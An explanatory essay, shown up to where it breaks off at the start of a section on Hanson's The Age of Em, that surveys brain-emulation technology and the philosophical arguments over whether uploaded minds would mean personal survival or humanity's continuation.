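# Whether a civilization of uploaded minds would count as humanity surviving

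## What brain emulation is, and three things "humanity" can mean

Whole-brain emulation is a proposed technology for running a particular person's mind on a computer. Engineers would map the person's brain in enough detail to build a software model of it. If the model were accurate, it would think, remember and act as that person would. Nobody has done this with a human brain. Philosophers, economists and people who study risks to humanity's future have written about it for decades, and they disagree about what it would mean if emulations made up the whole population.

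Suppose that in 2150 ten billion emulations run on computers and no biological humans remain. The emulations work, quarrel, write music and hold elections. Many of them remember a childhood in a human body. The scenario leaves open for now how the biological humans disappeared.

Well-informed people could accept that description and still disagree about whether humanity survived. Part of the disagreement is about whether a computer model of a brain has any experiences, and whether that model is the same person who was scanned. The rest is about what "humanity" means, and it would remain even if everyone agreed on those two questions.

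### From a brain to a running emulation

The standard account of brain emulation is Sandberg and Bostrom's *Whole Brain Emulation* (2008). The idea is to scan the structure of a particular brain and build software that behaves in essentially the same way when it runs. On their account, nobody has to understand how a brain produces thought, which makes the project look less hopeless. The engineers need a list of the brain's parts, the connections between them, and the rules by which each part changes from moment to moment. If they get those right, the behaviour should follow, much as a program that copies the workings of an old games console will run its games even if the programmer has never read the games' code.

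*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) describes how the work would go. While the subject is alive, researchers record as much of the brain's activity as they can, because a wiring diagram alone does not show how strongly neurons drive one another. After death, they preserve the structure of the tissue with chemicals, cut it into sections tens of nanometres thick, and image each section with an electron microscope, which can pick out single synapses, the junctions where one neuron signals to another. Software aligns the images and traces each neuron from slice to slice, and people correct its mistakes. The result is a connectome, a map of the neurons and their connections.

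In the interpretation stage, modellers work out each cell's type and each connection's strength, write equations for how the cells respond to input, and adjust the equations until the model's activity matches the recordings. A computer then runs the model. A brain that cannot sense or move is hard to test, and existing as one would be unpleasant, so the engineers also attach a body, either a robot or a simulated body in a virtual world. If the model then behaves differently from the original, something is missing from the map or the equations.

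Mapping and modelling are largely separate problems. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that even a perfect scan is useless without a working model to run it. Modellers cannot work out how neurons behave from the images alone, because electron microscopes capture very little of the brain's chemistry, which helps determine how a neuron responds. How much of that chemistry the model must include is an open question. Sandberg and Bostrom assume that there is some level of detail, coarser than individual atoms, below which the details don't matter. They concede that emulation may be infeasible if brains have no such level.

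An emulation differs from a good imitation, though the two are easy to confuse. Zanichelli and colleagues imagine a language model trained on someone's diary. It might reproduce the writer's style and opinions closely, but if a friend asked about a childhood event the diary leaves out, it would probably make something up. An emulation would either have the memory or report that it had none, because it copies the mechanism that produced the diary, and the diary is only a small part of that mechanism's output. The inhabitants of 2150 are emulations in this sense. If they were ten billion good imitations instead, it would be much easier to call their future the end of humanity.

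No one has emulated a human brain, and no one is close. The largest piece of human brain that researchers have mapped down to the synapses is about one cubic millimetre, or 0.00007 per cent of the whole. Software found some 16,000 cells in it. When Zanichelli and colleagues wrote, people had fully checked 104 of them, at more than three and a half hours per neuron. At that pace, a million people working full time would need about 150 years to check all 86 billion neurons in one brain. Automated tracing is improving fast, so nobody expects to do it that way, but the estimate gives a rough sense of how much work remains.

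Some computer models have as many neurons as a human brain. Zanichelli and colleagues review one with 86 billion, but its makers estimated the wiring from brain scans with a resolution of three millimetres, so it doesn't reproduce any person's actual connections. Other projects don't model the wiring at all. The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026) reports that a team at Stanford University plans to train an AI model on about 14,000 hours of brain imaging from roughly 100 people. The team calls the result a digital twin of the human brain, though it would not copy any particular person's. The Allen Institute, one of whose scientists co-wrote the emulation report, published *How far are we from a human brain simulation* in May 2026. It estimates that a true emulation of a human brain is likely a few decades away, well before 2150, and that full emulations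 of a fruit fly and a larval zebrafish are three to eight years away.

The description of 2150 also leaves out how people became emulations. The philosopher David Chalmers (2014), in *Mind Uploading*, distinguishes three procedures:

- In destructive uploading, technicians freeze the brain, record it layer by layer and load the results into a computer. The brain does not survive. This is the only procedure that resembles what laboratories now do with animal tissue, and Chalmers reports a widespread view that it may be the first to become feasible.
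- In gradual uploading, tiny devices enter a living brain and each one attaches itself to a neuron. Once a device can predict what its neuron will do, it takes the neuron's place, and the process goes on until no biological neurons are left. The person could stay awake throughout.
- In non-destructive uploading, some very fine scanner, or the same tiny devices used only as observers, would record the brain and leave it unharmed. Chalmers saw no such technology on the horizon, and Zanichelli and colleagues think that recording every neuron in a living human brain may be permanently out of reach.

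Time can also pass between the steps. Chalmers discusses people who have their brains frozen at death in the hope that someone will scan them later, though nobody knows whether freezing preserves enough. Some of the ten billion might therefore be people who died long before the technology existed.

The history behind the 2150 population depends on the uploading procedure. If everyone was uploaded destructively, the procedure itself left no biological humans. If everyone was uploaded non-destructively, the originals lived on alongside their emulations, grew old and died, and at some point people stopped having children.

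### Exact likeness and being the same one

The word "same" can mean either "exactly alike" or "one and the same individual," and this ambiguity causes a good deal of confusion in arguments about uploading. Philosophers call the second numerical identity. Two copies of a paperback can be exactly alike, but they are still two books. If you lend a friend your copy and it comes back stained, it is no longer exactly like the book you lent, but it is still that book.

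Chalmers applies the distinction to people by imagining a twin who matches him molecule for molecule. If someone kills Chalmers and spares the twin, Chalmers is still dead. So a successful emulation does not by itself guarantee that the original person survives, because it guarantees at most that the copy's mind works as the original's did. It does not rule out survival either. Chalmers gives arguments for both answers and remains unsure.

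Whether the emulation has a mind is a separate question. Functionalism is the view that a mind depends on how a system's parts interact, whatever they are made of. If functionalists are right, an accurate enough emulation of a conscious brain is almost certainly conscious.

Biological theorists of consciousness disagree because they think only living tissue can have experiences. If they are right, the emulations of 2150 hold elections and write music without feeling anything.

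Chalmers leans towards functionalism, partly because nobody can explain how neurons produce experience any better than how silicon could. That is a reason not to rule out conscious emulations, but it falls well short of showing that they would be conscious, and building them won't show it directly either. Sandberg and Bostrom count a model as an emulation of an individual brain if its activity resembles that brain's more than any other's. They list having experiences and continuing the original person as further criteria, but examine neither.

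### Three senses of "humanity"

In the plainest sense, humanity is the biological species *Homo sapiens*, which ends when its last member dies. On this reading, humanity is clearly extinct in 2150, no matter how well the emulations are doing or how much they remember.

People who hope that humanity will survive often don't have the species in mind. In *'Humanity'*, the philosopher Elizabeth Finneron-Burns imagines a virus that destroys everyone's ability to reason. *Homo sapiens* lives on without complex language, art or science, and she expects many people to say that humanity has ended. Conversely, our descendants might evolve over a very long time into something that could not interbreed with us. A biologist would then record the end of *Homo sapiens*, even though every generation had left children.

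That second case suggests that "humanity" can mean a lineage, made up of the people alive now and whatever descends from them. In this sense, whether humanity has survived in 2150 depends on what counts as descent. An emulation has no parents in the ordinary sense and carries no genes, but its memories, habits and attachments all come from a human brain, and it resembles its source far more closely than any child resembles a parent. People who think descent requires birth will say the lineage ended, while those who think what matters is handing on minds and cultures will say it continued. Biology does not settle which view is right.

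People also use "humanity" for a set of capacities they value in human beings, such as reason, culture and moral agency (the ability to recognise and act on moral reasons). The philosopher Toby Ord, whom Finneron-Burns quotes, would count new kinds of moral agent that we created as part of humanity. By this standard humanity survived in 2150 and may be flourishing, at least if functionalism is true. If functionalism is false, the emulations still produce the books and the arguments, and one has to decide whether the capacity to write a poem has any value apart from someone's experience of writing or reading it.

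Defining humanity by its capacities alone is too broad. Aliens who had never heard of Earth would count as humanity if they had music and ethics, which is surely wrong. Some writers therefore combine the senses. Bostrom requires intelligent life to have originated on Earth, which is a loose form of lineage. Finneron-Burns combines the capacities with the species, defining humanity as human bodies with reason, culture and flourishing. She concludes that humanity would be over in 2150 even if the emulations could do everything that humans can.

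Finneron-Burns sees that this needs a defence, since it is not obvious why bodies should matter apart from what people do with them. Drawing on the philosopher Bernard Williams, she argues that from the point of view of the universe it may make no difference who does the science and sings the songs, but it makes a difference to us, because we feel kinship with our own kind. This seems a good reason not to count an AI with no human past as humanity. It is less convincing against emulations, which she treats together with such AI. People may well feel kinship with an emulation that remembers growing up in the same house as they did, and if they do, the appeal to kinship is a reason to include it.

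### Extinction and existential catastrophe

Writers on the long-term future often focus less on extinction than on the broader category of existential catastrophe. Bostrom (2002) introduced the idea in *Existential Risks*, defining it as either the end of intelligent life that originated on Earth or the permanent and drastic loss of what that life could have become. On his account, the extinction of the human species is neither necessary nor sufficient for an existential catastrophe.

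Extinction is not necessary for an existential catastrophe, because a civilisation can be ruined for good while people live on. Bostrom's examples include a collapse from which survivors never regain modern technology, and a world government that freezes progress for ever. In another, a single upload repeatedly uses its intelligence to make itself more intelligent, gains power over everyone else, stops others from uploading, and remakes the world to suit its own preferences. Intelligent life continues in that world, but Bostrom still classes the outcome as a catastrophe because so little of what was possible and desirable comes about.

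The death of the last *Homo sapiens* would not be enough for an existential catastrophe either, since intelligent life from Earth might carry on in another form and do very well. Someone could therefore say without contradiction that in 2150 the human species is extinct and no existential catastrophe has occurred. Someone else could conclude that the same ten billion emulations have no experiences, and call the outcome about the worst catastrophe there could be. A third possibility is that the emulations are conscious but later generations slowly lose everything that made their lives worth having. Bostrom calls this kind of existential catastrophe a whimper.

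So a bare population figure for 2150 is not enough to go on. Eight cases each isolate one thing on which the answer may depend:

- one person whose brain a destructive scan uses up (personal identity);
- a whole generation that its own copies replace (lineage);
- the fruit fly, whose brain researchers have modelled almost neuron by neuron (accuracy);
- an AI model of the mouse visual cortex, which predicts neural activity without copying a whole mind (origin in a particular person);
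- an economy that runs on copies of a few people (diversity);
- emulations that employers have altered to make them better workers (editing);
- uploading that people choose, set against uploading that someone forces on them (consent);
- the ways in which risk researchers and forecasters classify such futures (the definition of extinction in use).

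## One person scanned destructively: survival or a copy

One of the ten billion emulations of 2150 came from a man we can call Dave, as Chalmers does. Technicians sliced and scanned Dave's brain to build the emulation, destroying the brain completely. When the emulation started up, it remembered signing the consent form and asked after Dave's wife, who is sure it is him.

Even if the emulation of Dave is accurate and conscious, and either assumption could be false, Dave may not have survived the scan. Perhaps he lost consciousness on the operating table and woke up in the computer. Or perhaps he died on the table, and somebody new began to exist some time later, with Dave's memories and the false belief that they were their own. The emulation would say the same things in either case, and it couldn't settle the matter by searching its memory, because the memories would be the same too.

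### The copy objection

The commonest objection to uploading is that the emulation is only a copy. Chalmers makes an argument out of it by changing one detail of the story. Suppose the scanner does no damage. Dave goes in, and afterwards there are two conscious beings, whom Chalmers calls BioDave and DigiDave. BioDave has the body and brain that Dave always had. It is natural to say that he is Dave, and that he keeps Dave's possessions and friends, while DigiDave is a newcomer who presumably has some rights but not those ones. The argument then runs:

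1. If the scan leaves the brain intact, DigiDave is not Dave.
2. If DigiDave is not Dave when the scan leaves the brain intact, he is not Dave when the scan destroys it either.
3. So when the scan destroys the brain, DigiDave is not Dave.

This is hard to dismiss because the computer runs the same program on the same data in both stories. The only difference is what happens to some tissue in another room, and it is odd to think that destroying the tissue could put Dave into the computer if he wasn't there already.

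Someone who thinks Dave survived has to reject one of the premises. One way is to adopt a closest-continuer theory, associated with the philosopher Robert Nozick. On this theory a person lives on as whichever later being is most closely related to him, provided the relation is close enough. While BioDave exists, he is the closest continuer. If the scan destroys BioDave's brain, DigiDave becomes the closest continuer, so the second premise is false. But then whether DigiDave is Dave depends on whether BioDave's brain survives, which has nothing to do with DigiDave himself. Chalmers expects some people to find that unacceptable.

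In *The Central Dogma of Transhumanism*, the philosopher Olson argues against a related rule, that psychological continuity keeps a person in existence only if it does not branch. For all you know, Martians are scanning your brain right now and starting up a duplicate. If they are, a strict no-branching rule implies that you have just ceased to exist and that someone with your body and false memories is reading this, though nobody would notice. A defender can add that whoever keeps the original body survives, which the closest-continuer theory also implies here. But then bodily continuity matters, and the defender needs to explain why it matters only when there is a duplicate.

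The other response is to reject the first premise and say that DigiDave is Dave even while BioDave is alive. BioDave has at least as good a claim, so he must be Dave as well. But if both are Dave, they are the same person, even though one may be asleep while the other is playing chess.

Chalmers thinks the optimist's best reply is to treat the harmless scan as a case of fission, in which one person divides into two. On this view, Dave isn't identical to either of the two, but he survives as both. Many philosophers don't think this is a contradiction, though it sounds like one.

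### Parfit's travellers

The reply comes from the philosopher Derek Parfit, who set out two cases in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). *Personal Identity and Uploading* (Walker 2011) quotes both. In the teletransporter case, a traveller presses a green button on Earth. A scanner destroys his brain and body while recording the exact state of all his cells. The record reaches Mars by radio in three minutes, and a machine there builds an exactly similar body out of new matter. About an hour after the traveller loses consciousness, somebody wakes up on Mars remembering the green button. Unlike Dave, this person is flesh and blood, so the case separates the copy objection from doubts about whether a computer can have experiences.

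In the branch-line case, the same traveller presses the button some years later and nothing seems to happen. The attendant explains that the new scanner records people without destroying them, so the traveller is still on Earth and his replica is on Mars. But the scanner has damaged the traveller's heart, and he has a few days to live. Most people who imagine themselves in his place feel that they are about to die, and that having a healthy replica on Mars doesn't change this. Parfit argues that this feeling is mistaken and that the traveller's prospect is about as good as ordinary survival.

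His reasons are clearest in a different thought experiment, about dividing a brain. Surgeons sometimes remove half of a patient's brain to treat epilepsy, and doctors and families say that the patient survived. Now imagine that surgeons move each half of one patient's brain into a body of its own, and that both halves go on working. If only one half had survived, the patient would have survived as the person with that half. When both survive, he can't be both people, because they are two and he was one, and it would be arbitrary to choose between them. So he is neither. Yet his relation to each of them lacks nothing that it would have had if the other half had died, so it would be strange to treat the two successful operations as a death.

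Parfit concludes that what matters in survival is relation R, not identity. Relation R is psychological continuity, together with the direct links of memory and character that make it up. In ordinary life R connects a person to exactly one future person, so nobody needs to distinguish it from identity. Dave has R to both BioDave and DigiDave, and he would have it to DigiDave even if BioDave were gone. If someone who knew this still asked whether DigiDave is really Dave, Parfit would answer that the question is empty, because there is no further fact to report. He admitted, though, that he never quite lost the suspicion that the teletransporter would kill him.

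One remaining problem is that if what matters about Dave continues in both BioDave and DigiDave, it is unclear who gets the house, a question Chalmers thinks is uncomfortable for Parfit's followers. The other problem concerns the man whose brain the technicians sliced. The halves in the thought experiment were parts of the patient's own living brain, whereas the emulation was never part of Dave's brain and got his memories through a microscope and a hard drive. Parfit thinks any reliable cause will do, but someone could accept everything he says about divided brains and still insist that the memories must pass down through the brain itself.

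### Replacing the brain a little at a time

Chalmers argues for the opposite conclusion, starting with a slower procedure. Each month, surgeons replace one per cent of Dave's brain with a silicon circuit that does exactly the same job. After a hundred months, his brain is entirely artificial.

Chalmers first has to show that someone whose brain is replaced part by part is still conscious at the end. If consciousness were lost along the way, it would either vanish suddenly when one part was swapped or fade gradually. If it vanished suddenly, the surgeons could divide the part responsible into ten smaller ones, swap those in turn, and keep subdividing until replacing a single neuron ended all consciousness. Chalmers finds this extremely unlikely. If it faded, then at some stage the person would have lost, say, his experience of colour, yet would sincerely insist that nothing had changed, because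 each new part does what the old one did. He would be conscious but badly mistaken about his own experience. Chalmers thinks it far more plausible that consciousness stays throughout. Someone convinced that only living tissue can have experiences could accept the fading instead, but would have to believe that such people could exist.

The argument about identity is short:

1. After each month's operation, the person in the bed is the same person as before it.
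2. If that is true of every month, the person at the end of the hundred months is the same as the person at the beginning.
3. So the man with the artificial brain is Dave.

The second step only applies the rule that if a is b and b is c, then a is c, so any weak point is in the claim that Dave survives each month. But denying that claim means saying that a one per cent change killed Dave in some particular month, and the surgeons could again shrink the step until the fatal change was one neuron, which everybody loses at times without dying. One could say instead that survival comes in degrees, and that Dave died little by little over eight years. Chalmers replies that the matter in everyone's brain gets replaced over the years, and few people believe that this is slowly killing them. He adds that if Dave is awake the whole time, he has a single continuous stream of consciousness from start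 to finish, which Chalmers regards as an extremely strong reason to say that the same person is still there.

Then he speeds the process up. It is hard to see why Dave should survive a replacement that takes years and not one that takes hours, or why minutes should be worse than hours. At the limit, the whole brain goes at once. So:

1. Dave survives gradual replacement.
2. If Dave survives gradual replacement, he survives having his whole brain replaced in an instant.
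3. So Dave survives instant uploading.

Chalmers thinks the pessimist's best reply is to attack the conditional. Many people believe that a ship whose owners replace every plank over many years is the same ship, and that a replica built from scratch is a different one. The pessimist might say that a person likewise survives gradual replacement because of the intermediate stages, in which old and new parts work together. Chalmers doubts this reply because the question about the ship looks partly verbal, a matter of what people decide to call the same ship, while the question whether Dave wakes up does not.

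The two arguments cannot both be sound. Chalmers is inclined to think the person would survive, but he would hesitate to undergo destructive scanning himself. He is confident only that gradual replacement is the safest method.

### Whether speed and distance matter

Wiley and Koene (2016), in *The Fallacy of Favoring Gradual Replacement Mind Uploading Over Scan-and-Copy*, argue that it is inconsistent to accept gradual replacement but refuse a destructive scan, as many people would. Neither is neutral about uploading, since Koene founded Carboncopies, which promotes brain emulation, and Wiley is a fellow of the Brain Preservation Foundation. But their argument doesn't depend on liking the technology.

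To remove distractions, Wiley and Koene suppose that both procedures produce the same object down to the last atom, an artificial brain with billions of artificial neurons. In one procedure, engineers use a scan to build it across the room. In the other, tiny devices gradually take over from the neurons inside the skull. They connect the two by imagining an intermediate procedure, in which all the devices in the skull take over at once when someone flips a master switch.

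The master switch produces the new brain in the skull and the scan produces it across the room, but both move the work that Dave's neurons do. A device can't occupy the same place as the neuron it replaces, so under the switch each neuron's job moves ten to a hundred microns. Over a whole brain, these moves add up to hundreds or even thousands of kilometres. Anyone who accepts the switch and rejects the scan must therefore say that a move of microns is harmless but a move of metres is fatal. There would have to be either a distance at which moving slightly farther kills Dave, or a range of distances over which brains that match atom for atom contain different percentages of him because of where they are. Wiley and Koene see no reason to believe in either.

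They then apply the same reasoning to speed, to connect the master switch with gradual replacement. The devices would have to replace 10,000 neurons every second to finish a brain in a hundred days, or a million every second to finish in one day. Anyone who thinks speed matters must either find the rate at which replacement becomes fatal or again accept a blend of Dave and somebody else.

This argument may be a version of the old puzzle about the heap of sand, in which taking away one grain never seems to turn a heap into something else, yet a single grain is not a heap. Wiley and Koene answer that everybody agrees the heap and the grain are different, but people disagree about whether the two ends of the series differ in uploading. That is a fair answer unless someone can give an independent reason to think the ends differ.

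*Selective Optimism about Mind-Uploading* (Weber, 2025) argues that the speed of replacement can matter, starting with ordinary objects such as cars. A garage that fits a new part at each service returns the same car, but a garage that throws out every part in one day and assembles the same model from new ones hands over a new car. Almost everyone agrees about this, including most specialists in metaphysics.

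On Weber's explanation, a lasting object has to bring about its own later states, which philosophers call immanent causation. A car, for example, is red today because it was red yesterday. When a mechanic fits one new part, nearly all the parts that determine what the car will be like tomorrow are old ones, and after a while the new part counts as old too. In Weber's toy model of an object with a hundred parts, a new part takes three units of time to become an old one. If one part changes in each unit of time, 97 of the hundred are old at any given moment once the process is under way. The figure is 85 at five parts per unit, 70 at ten, and zero if all the parts change at once.

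In the master-switch case, the devices alone determine the new brain's first state, and the old brain doesn't live on in it. The same is true of a scan. But in gradual replacement, a single brain changes its material. Weber adds the widely held view that a person survives as long as the same brain, or whatever it has become, keeps their mental life going. It follows that Dave could have survived gradual replacement and that the slicing killed him. Olson had doubted that anyone would defend both conclusions.

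Weber's model allows faster replacement than he suggests. Suppose the devices replaced a whole brain in one day at a steady rate, and each needed an hour to settle in. At any moment, about four per cent of the brain would still be settling in, which is close to his slowest case. So on his account a day might be slow enough for Dave. There must still be a borderline somewhere between a day and an instant. Weber admits that borderline cases of one's own survival are hard to accept, but points out that everyone already has to accept them for cars and trees. This answers the charge that the borderline is arbitrary only if people persist in the way that cars do.

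Wiley and Koene compare people with books and songs. Two printed copies of a novel are the same novel, no matter how quickly the second was printed. The dispute about speed therefore depends on whether Dave is more like a car, which favors Weber's view, or more like a novel, which favors Wiley and Koene's.

### Dave as an animal or a brain

Olson thinks that Dave is a human animal, because that is what Dave saw when he looked in the mirror. Olson's argument against uploading needs only that Dave is a material thing of some kind. A material thing can replace all its matter gradually, as animals do, but it cannot survive replacing it all at once. Nobody can send a stone or a dog by telegraph. A scan collects information about Dave's brain but leaves the brain itself behind, perhaps in slices. However well the computer runs, it was never an embryo, as Dave once was.

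Olson also asks what would count as making a mere copy. In his example, two societies hold the same scan of the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein, made shortly before he died. The British society has a long list of questions about his work and wants to put them to a replica, because it fears the interrogation would be traumatic. The Austrian society wants Wittgenstein himself, to attract visitors. Both would have to run the same program on the same data. So if uploading can bring a person back, nothing distinguishes bringing Wittgenstein back from making someone just like him, and Olson considers it indisputable that there is a difference.

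The main difficulty for the view that people are animals comes from cases where the animal and the mind are separated. In one that Weber describes, surgeons destroy every part of a man except his brain, which they keep alive and working. His thoughts continue without a break, so he seems to survive, though most of the animal is gone. Some animalists reply that the animal survives as long as its brain does. Others say that the brain is an organ like any other, and Weber notes that they might have to accept its gradual replacement, since a man with a silicon brain would still be the same organism if his heart and lungs kept working. This disagreement doesn't affect Dave's case, because neither his brain nor the rest of his body survived.

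The philosophers Joe Corabi and Susan Schneider are also pessimists and reject both procedures. On their view a person is a concrete thing with a location, so to get into the computer, Dave would have to jump there from his skull without passing through the space between. Wiley and Koene, who quote this objection, reply that minds have no location. Corabi and Schneider also hold that material things cannot have gaps in their existence, and a scan would leave Dave with one between the slicing and the start of the program. Olson says he can't follow their argument against gaps, though he suspects it relies on a requirement of immanent causation.

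One objection to gradual replacement is that, however long it takes, there must be a dramatic moment when the computer assembles the data and a new mind starts up. Chalmers answers that this misunderstands the procedure, because the system goes from wholly biological to 99 per cent biological and so on down, and nothing ever starts up. He seems to be right about that, but his answer doesn't help someone whose brain is sliced and scanned, because their emulation does start up at a particular moment.

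### Dave as something like a book

Goldwater (2021), in *Uploads, Faxes, and You*, argues that uploading could work only if minds were abstract objects. Goldwater compares uploading to faxing, in which one machine sends the information on a sheet of paper and another prints it on a different sheet. Uploading likewise transfers only information. A person could therefore be uploaded if they were the information in their brain, but not if they were the brain itself or anything else that stores the information, just as the original sheet of paper can't be sent down a telephone line.

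A novel survives the burning of its manuscript if a library has scanned the text, because any copy of a novel is as good as any other, but a painting that burns is lost, however good the photographs. Goldwater observes that all the leading theories of personal identity treat people like paintings in this respect. That includes the theory that memory makes the person, which might seem to support uploading. When its defenders imagine a memory moving from one body to another, they usually imagine a transplanted brain or soul, which moves the original rather than copying it.

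This also gives Goldwater an objection to Chalmers. Replacing a sheet of paper fibre by fibre is not a slow way of faxing it, since there is still only one sheet at the end and nobody has received anything. Similarly, someone whose neurons have all been replaced with silicon is a cyborg, and no information about him has been sent anywhere. So even if Dave would have survived gradual replacement, it doesn't follow that he would have survived a scan, because a scan isn't a very fast version of gradual replacement. This is a good objection to describing the two as ends of one scale. It has less force against the master switch, which is a fast version of gradual replacement, so a defender of Chalmers could start there and try to extend the conclusion to the scan using Wiley and Koene's argument about distance.

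Goldwater takes no position on whether minds are abstract. Olson thinks the idea is hopeless, because a pattern that many things can share is like a colour or a number, and those don't do anything. Dave sleeps and wakes up, which a pattern never does. Dave's body also contains countless patterns, including the one formed by the food in his gut, so somebody would have to explain why just one of them can think. Goldwater answers that some abstract things do change, since an author can revise a novel and not merely one copy of it. Goldwater also points out that people who believe in souls can say "I run fast" even though the body does the running. These replies show that the idea is not absurd, but they don't give much reason to believe it.

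Walker tries to show that the emulation can be both a copy and Dave's survival, using the philosophical distinction between types and tokens. The word "the" appears about twenty times on a typical page, and these are twenty tokens of one type. Every printed *Hamlet* is likewise a token of a single type, which is why the play outlived Shakespeare's manuscript. Walker says the same is true of people, so the slicing destroyed Dave's token, but his type continued in the emulation. A thousand emulations would be a thousand tokens of the Dave type, and nobody would need to work out which was the real one.

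Walker supports this with two stories. In one, aliens warn you that you will have a massive stroke within twelve hours, and offer to make a replica of you without the faulty arteries. Only one of the two bodies can live. Most of the people Walker has asked would choose the replica, though they would regret the loss. In the other, scientists discover that alien machines have been replacing everyone's body every night to protect them from radiation. Walker doubts that anyone would say they were born this morning and that the children at breakfast are somebody else's.

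The story of the nightly replacements is more telling, because the people in it have nothing to gain by deciding that they survive. But it shows at most how people would go on talking and behaving, and they might go on that way even if each of them lived for only a day. In the stroke story, people might choose the replica for the sake of their families or their work. Walker sees this and stipulates that the choice must be selfish, but people who took this stipulation seriously might answer differently. Before the scan, Dave was also afraid of never waking up again. Knowing that something of his type will wake up reassures him only if he already believes that this amounts to waking up himself.

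### Dividing in two

Wiley and Koene in the end recommend a different model, branching identity, for scans that leave the brain unharmed. On this view a mind can split in two, and both results are equally continuations of it, so neither is the original or the copy. They refer readers to Michael Cerullo for the full version. Cerullo holds that the person's consciousness really continues in both branches. He disagrees here with Parfit, who thought that no deep fact about the continuing self was at stake.

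The standoff between BioDave and DigiDave shows the appeal of branching. Carboncopies' *Nondestructive Mind Uploading and the Stream of Consciousness* describes the standoff from DigiDave's side. He wakes up convinced that the procedure worked, and BioDave wakes up just as convinced that it failed. The usual verdict is that DigiDave is wrong because BioDave disagrees with him. But both remember walking into the clinic, and each has only his own experience as evidence. Defenders of branching can say that each is right about himself but wrong if he thinks the other is an impostor.

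The model also removes the problem of divided brains. If a patient's consciousness continues when one half of his brain survives, it should continue in each half when both survive, since what happens in one skull ought not to depend on what happens in another. But "the same person" can then no longer mean numerical identity, because BioDave and DigiDave are two people and Dave can't be identical to both. The model also leaves it unclear what Dave should expect before the scan. He can't expect to see both the clinic and the inside of a simulated room, because nobody will see both. Telling him that he will see one and also see the other doesn't tell him much about what it will be like.

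### What philosophers believe

*The 2020 PhilPapers Survey*, by Bourget and Chalmers, polled 1,785 English-speaking philosophers around the world on a hundred philosophical questions. One was whether mind uploading, described as "brain replaced by digital emulation", is survival or death. According to PhilPapers' *Survey Results*, 27 per cent of the 1,016 philosophers counted accepted or leaned towards survival, 54 per cent accepted or leaned towards death, and 19 per cent gave some other response. On the teletransporter, 35 per cent of the 1,575 counted favoured survival and 40 per cent death.

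The majority for death probably reflects more than the copy objection. Only a third of the philosophers who answered a question about consciousness favoured functionalism, so some of those who chose death must have thought that the emulation would have no experiences. The uploading question also doesn't specify whether the brain is destroyed all at once or gradually. The teletransporter question is a cleaner test of the copy objection, because the person who steps out has an ordinary living brain. Philosophers are close to evenly divided on that question.

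Philosophers' answers seem to follow their theories of personal identity. In an earlier PhilPapers survey, from 2009, those who thought identity is psychological chose survival in the teletransporter over death by 67 per cent to 22. Those who thought it is biological chose death by 70 per cent to 12. PhilPapers warns against comparing the totals of the two surveys, since the groups were different. A poll is a poor basis for deciding what to do about one's own brain, but the figures show that Dave has no expert consensus to defer to.

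### What Dave can expect

The table applies the main views to Dave, assuming throughout that the emulation is accurate and conscious.

| View | If the scan destroys his brain | If the scan leaves his brain unharmed |
|---|---|---|
| He is an organism (Olson), or lasts as long as the same mental hardware does (Weber) | He dies, and the emulation is someone new | He lives on in his body, and the emulation is someone new |
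| He is his closest continuer (Nozick) | He lives on as the emulation | He lives on in his body only |
| Identity is not what matters (Parfit) | Everything that matters to him continues in the emulation | Everything that matters continues twice over |
| He is both a type and a token (Walker) | His token ends and his type goes on | His token and type go on in his body, and his type also goes on in the emulation |
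| Minds can branch (Cerullo) | He lives on as the emulation | He lives on as both |

How much he should worry depends on when he has the scan. If he is healthy and forty, he risks the rest of his life on a disputed theory of personal identity, and Chalmers's advice to wait for gradual replacement makes sense. If he is going to die tomorrow whatever he does, he loses at most a day even if Olson is right, and his family is left with someone who loves them and remembers everything he did.

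The choice is harder when something other than a scan might save the patient. In *From Carbon to Silicon*, a philosophy thesis from the California Institute of Technology, Taveira (2025) imagines a patient with hours to live after a car crash. Surgeons can scan his brain and let a supercomputer run a new body, or attempt a dangerous transplant of his brain into another body. If Weber is right, the patient should take the transplant however poor the odds, because he cannot survive the scan. If Parfit is right, the patient should pick whichever operation is more likely to work.

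## A generation replaced by its copies: Hanson and Caplan on whether humanity continues

Suppose Olson and Weber are right, and a destructive scan kills whoever undergoes it. Then Dave died on the table, and by 2150 everyone else who chose a scan has died the same way. Ten billion emulations wrongly remember being those people. Even so many deaths may not mean the end of humanity. Everyone who was alive in 1850 has died, and humanity continued because there were children.

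Finneron-Burns compares humanity to a forest. Each tree eventually dies, and the forest lasts only if new trees grow. The comparison doesn't settle what counts as a new tree. If a pine grew wherever an oak fell, there would still be a forest, but the oak forest would be gone. So someone who thinks Dave is dead still has to decide whether the emulations succeed the dead as children succeed their parents.

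### Mind children

The idea that machines could be our children gets its usual name from *Mind Children*, a 1988 book by the roboticist Hans Moravec. He argued that humans depend on their genes and on a growing stock of culture, kept in nervous systems, libraries and computers. In passages that appear in organism.earth's *All quotes from Hans Moravec's*, he predicts that machines will one day maintain, reproduce and improve themselves. Culture could then pass from one generation of machines to the next without human biology. Moravec looks forward to this world, in which he says the human race has been "usurped by its own artificial progeny".

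He also noticed that a person's genes usually survive ordinary death, reshuffled in children and relatives, but most of what the person learned does not. Uploading would reverse this by keeping the memories and dropping the genes.

Moravec (1989), in *After Life*, describes how uploading might work. A robot surgeon scans the top few millimetres of a conscious patient's brain and writes a program that models them. The patient presses a button to switch between the tissue and the program, and feels no difference. The surgeon then removes the tissue and repeats the process on each layer until the skull is empty. The patient, who never lost his train of thought, wakes in a new body. The mind children in this story are robots that engineers build, not the patients. Uploading is for human parents who would rather not spend a long life having the machines' discoveries explained to them in baby talk.

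Other people conflate surviving as an upload with having descendants. The Guardian's *Are 'mind children' the future of reproduction?* (2026) opens with a dinner in Silicon Valley where, in one guest's paraphrase, the host told a table of AI workers that they were the last generation who would need to think about procreating biologically, and that they could upload their consciousnesses instead. But if uploading preserves the guests, it only extends their lives, and it produces a new generation only if it kills them and creates new people, whom they will never meet.

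### Caplan's complaint

In *The Age of Em* (2016), the economist Robin Hanson tried to work out what society would be like once emulations, which he calls ems, do nearly all the work. Biological humans still exist in his scenario but live far from the em cities, mostly in comfortable retirement on their investments. The ems greatly outnumber them and think much faster.

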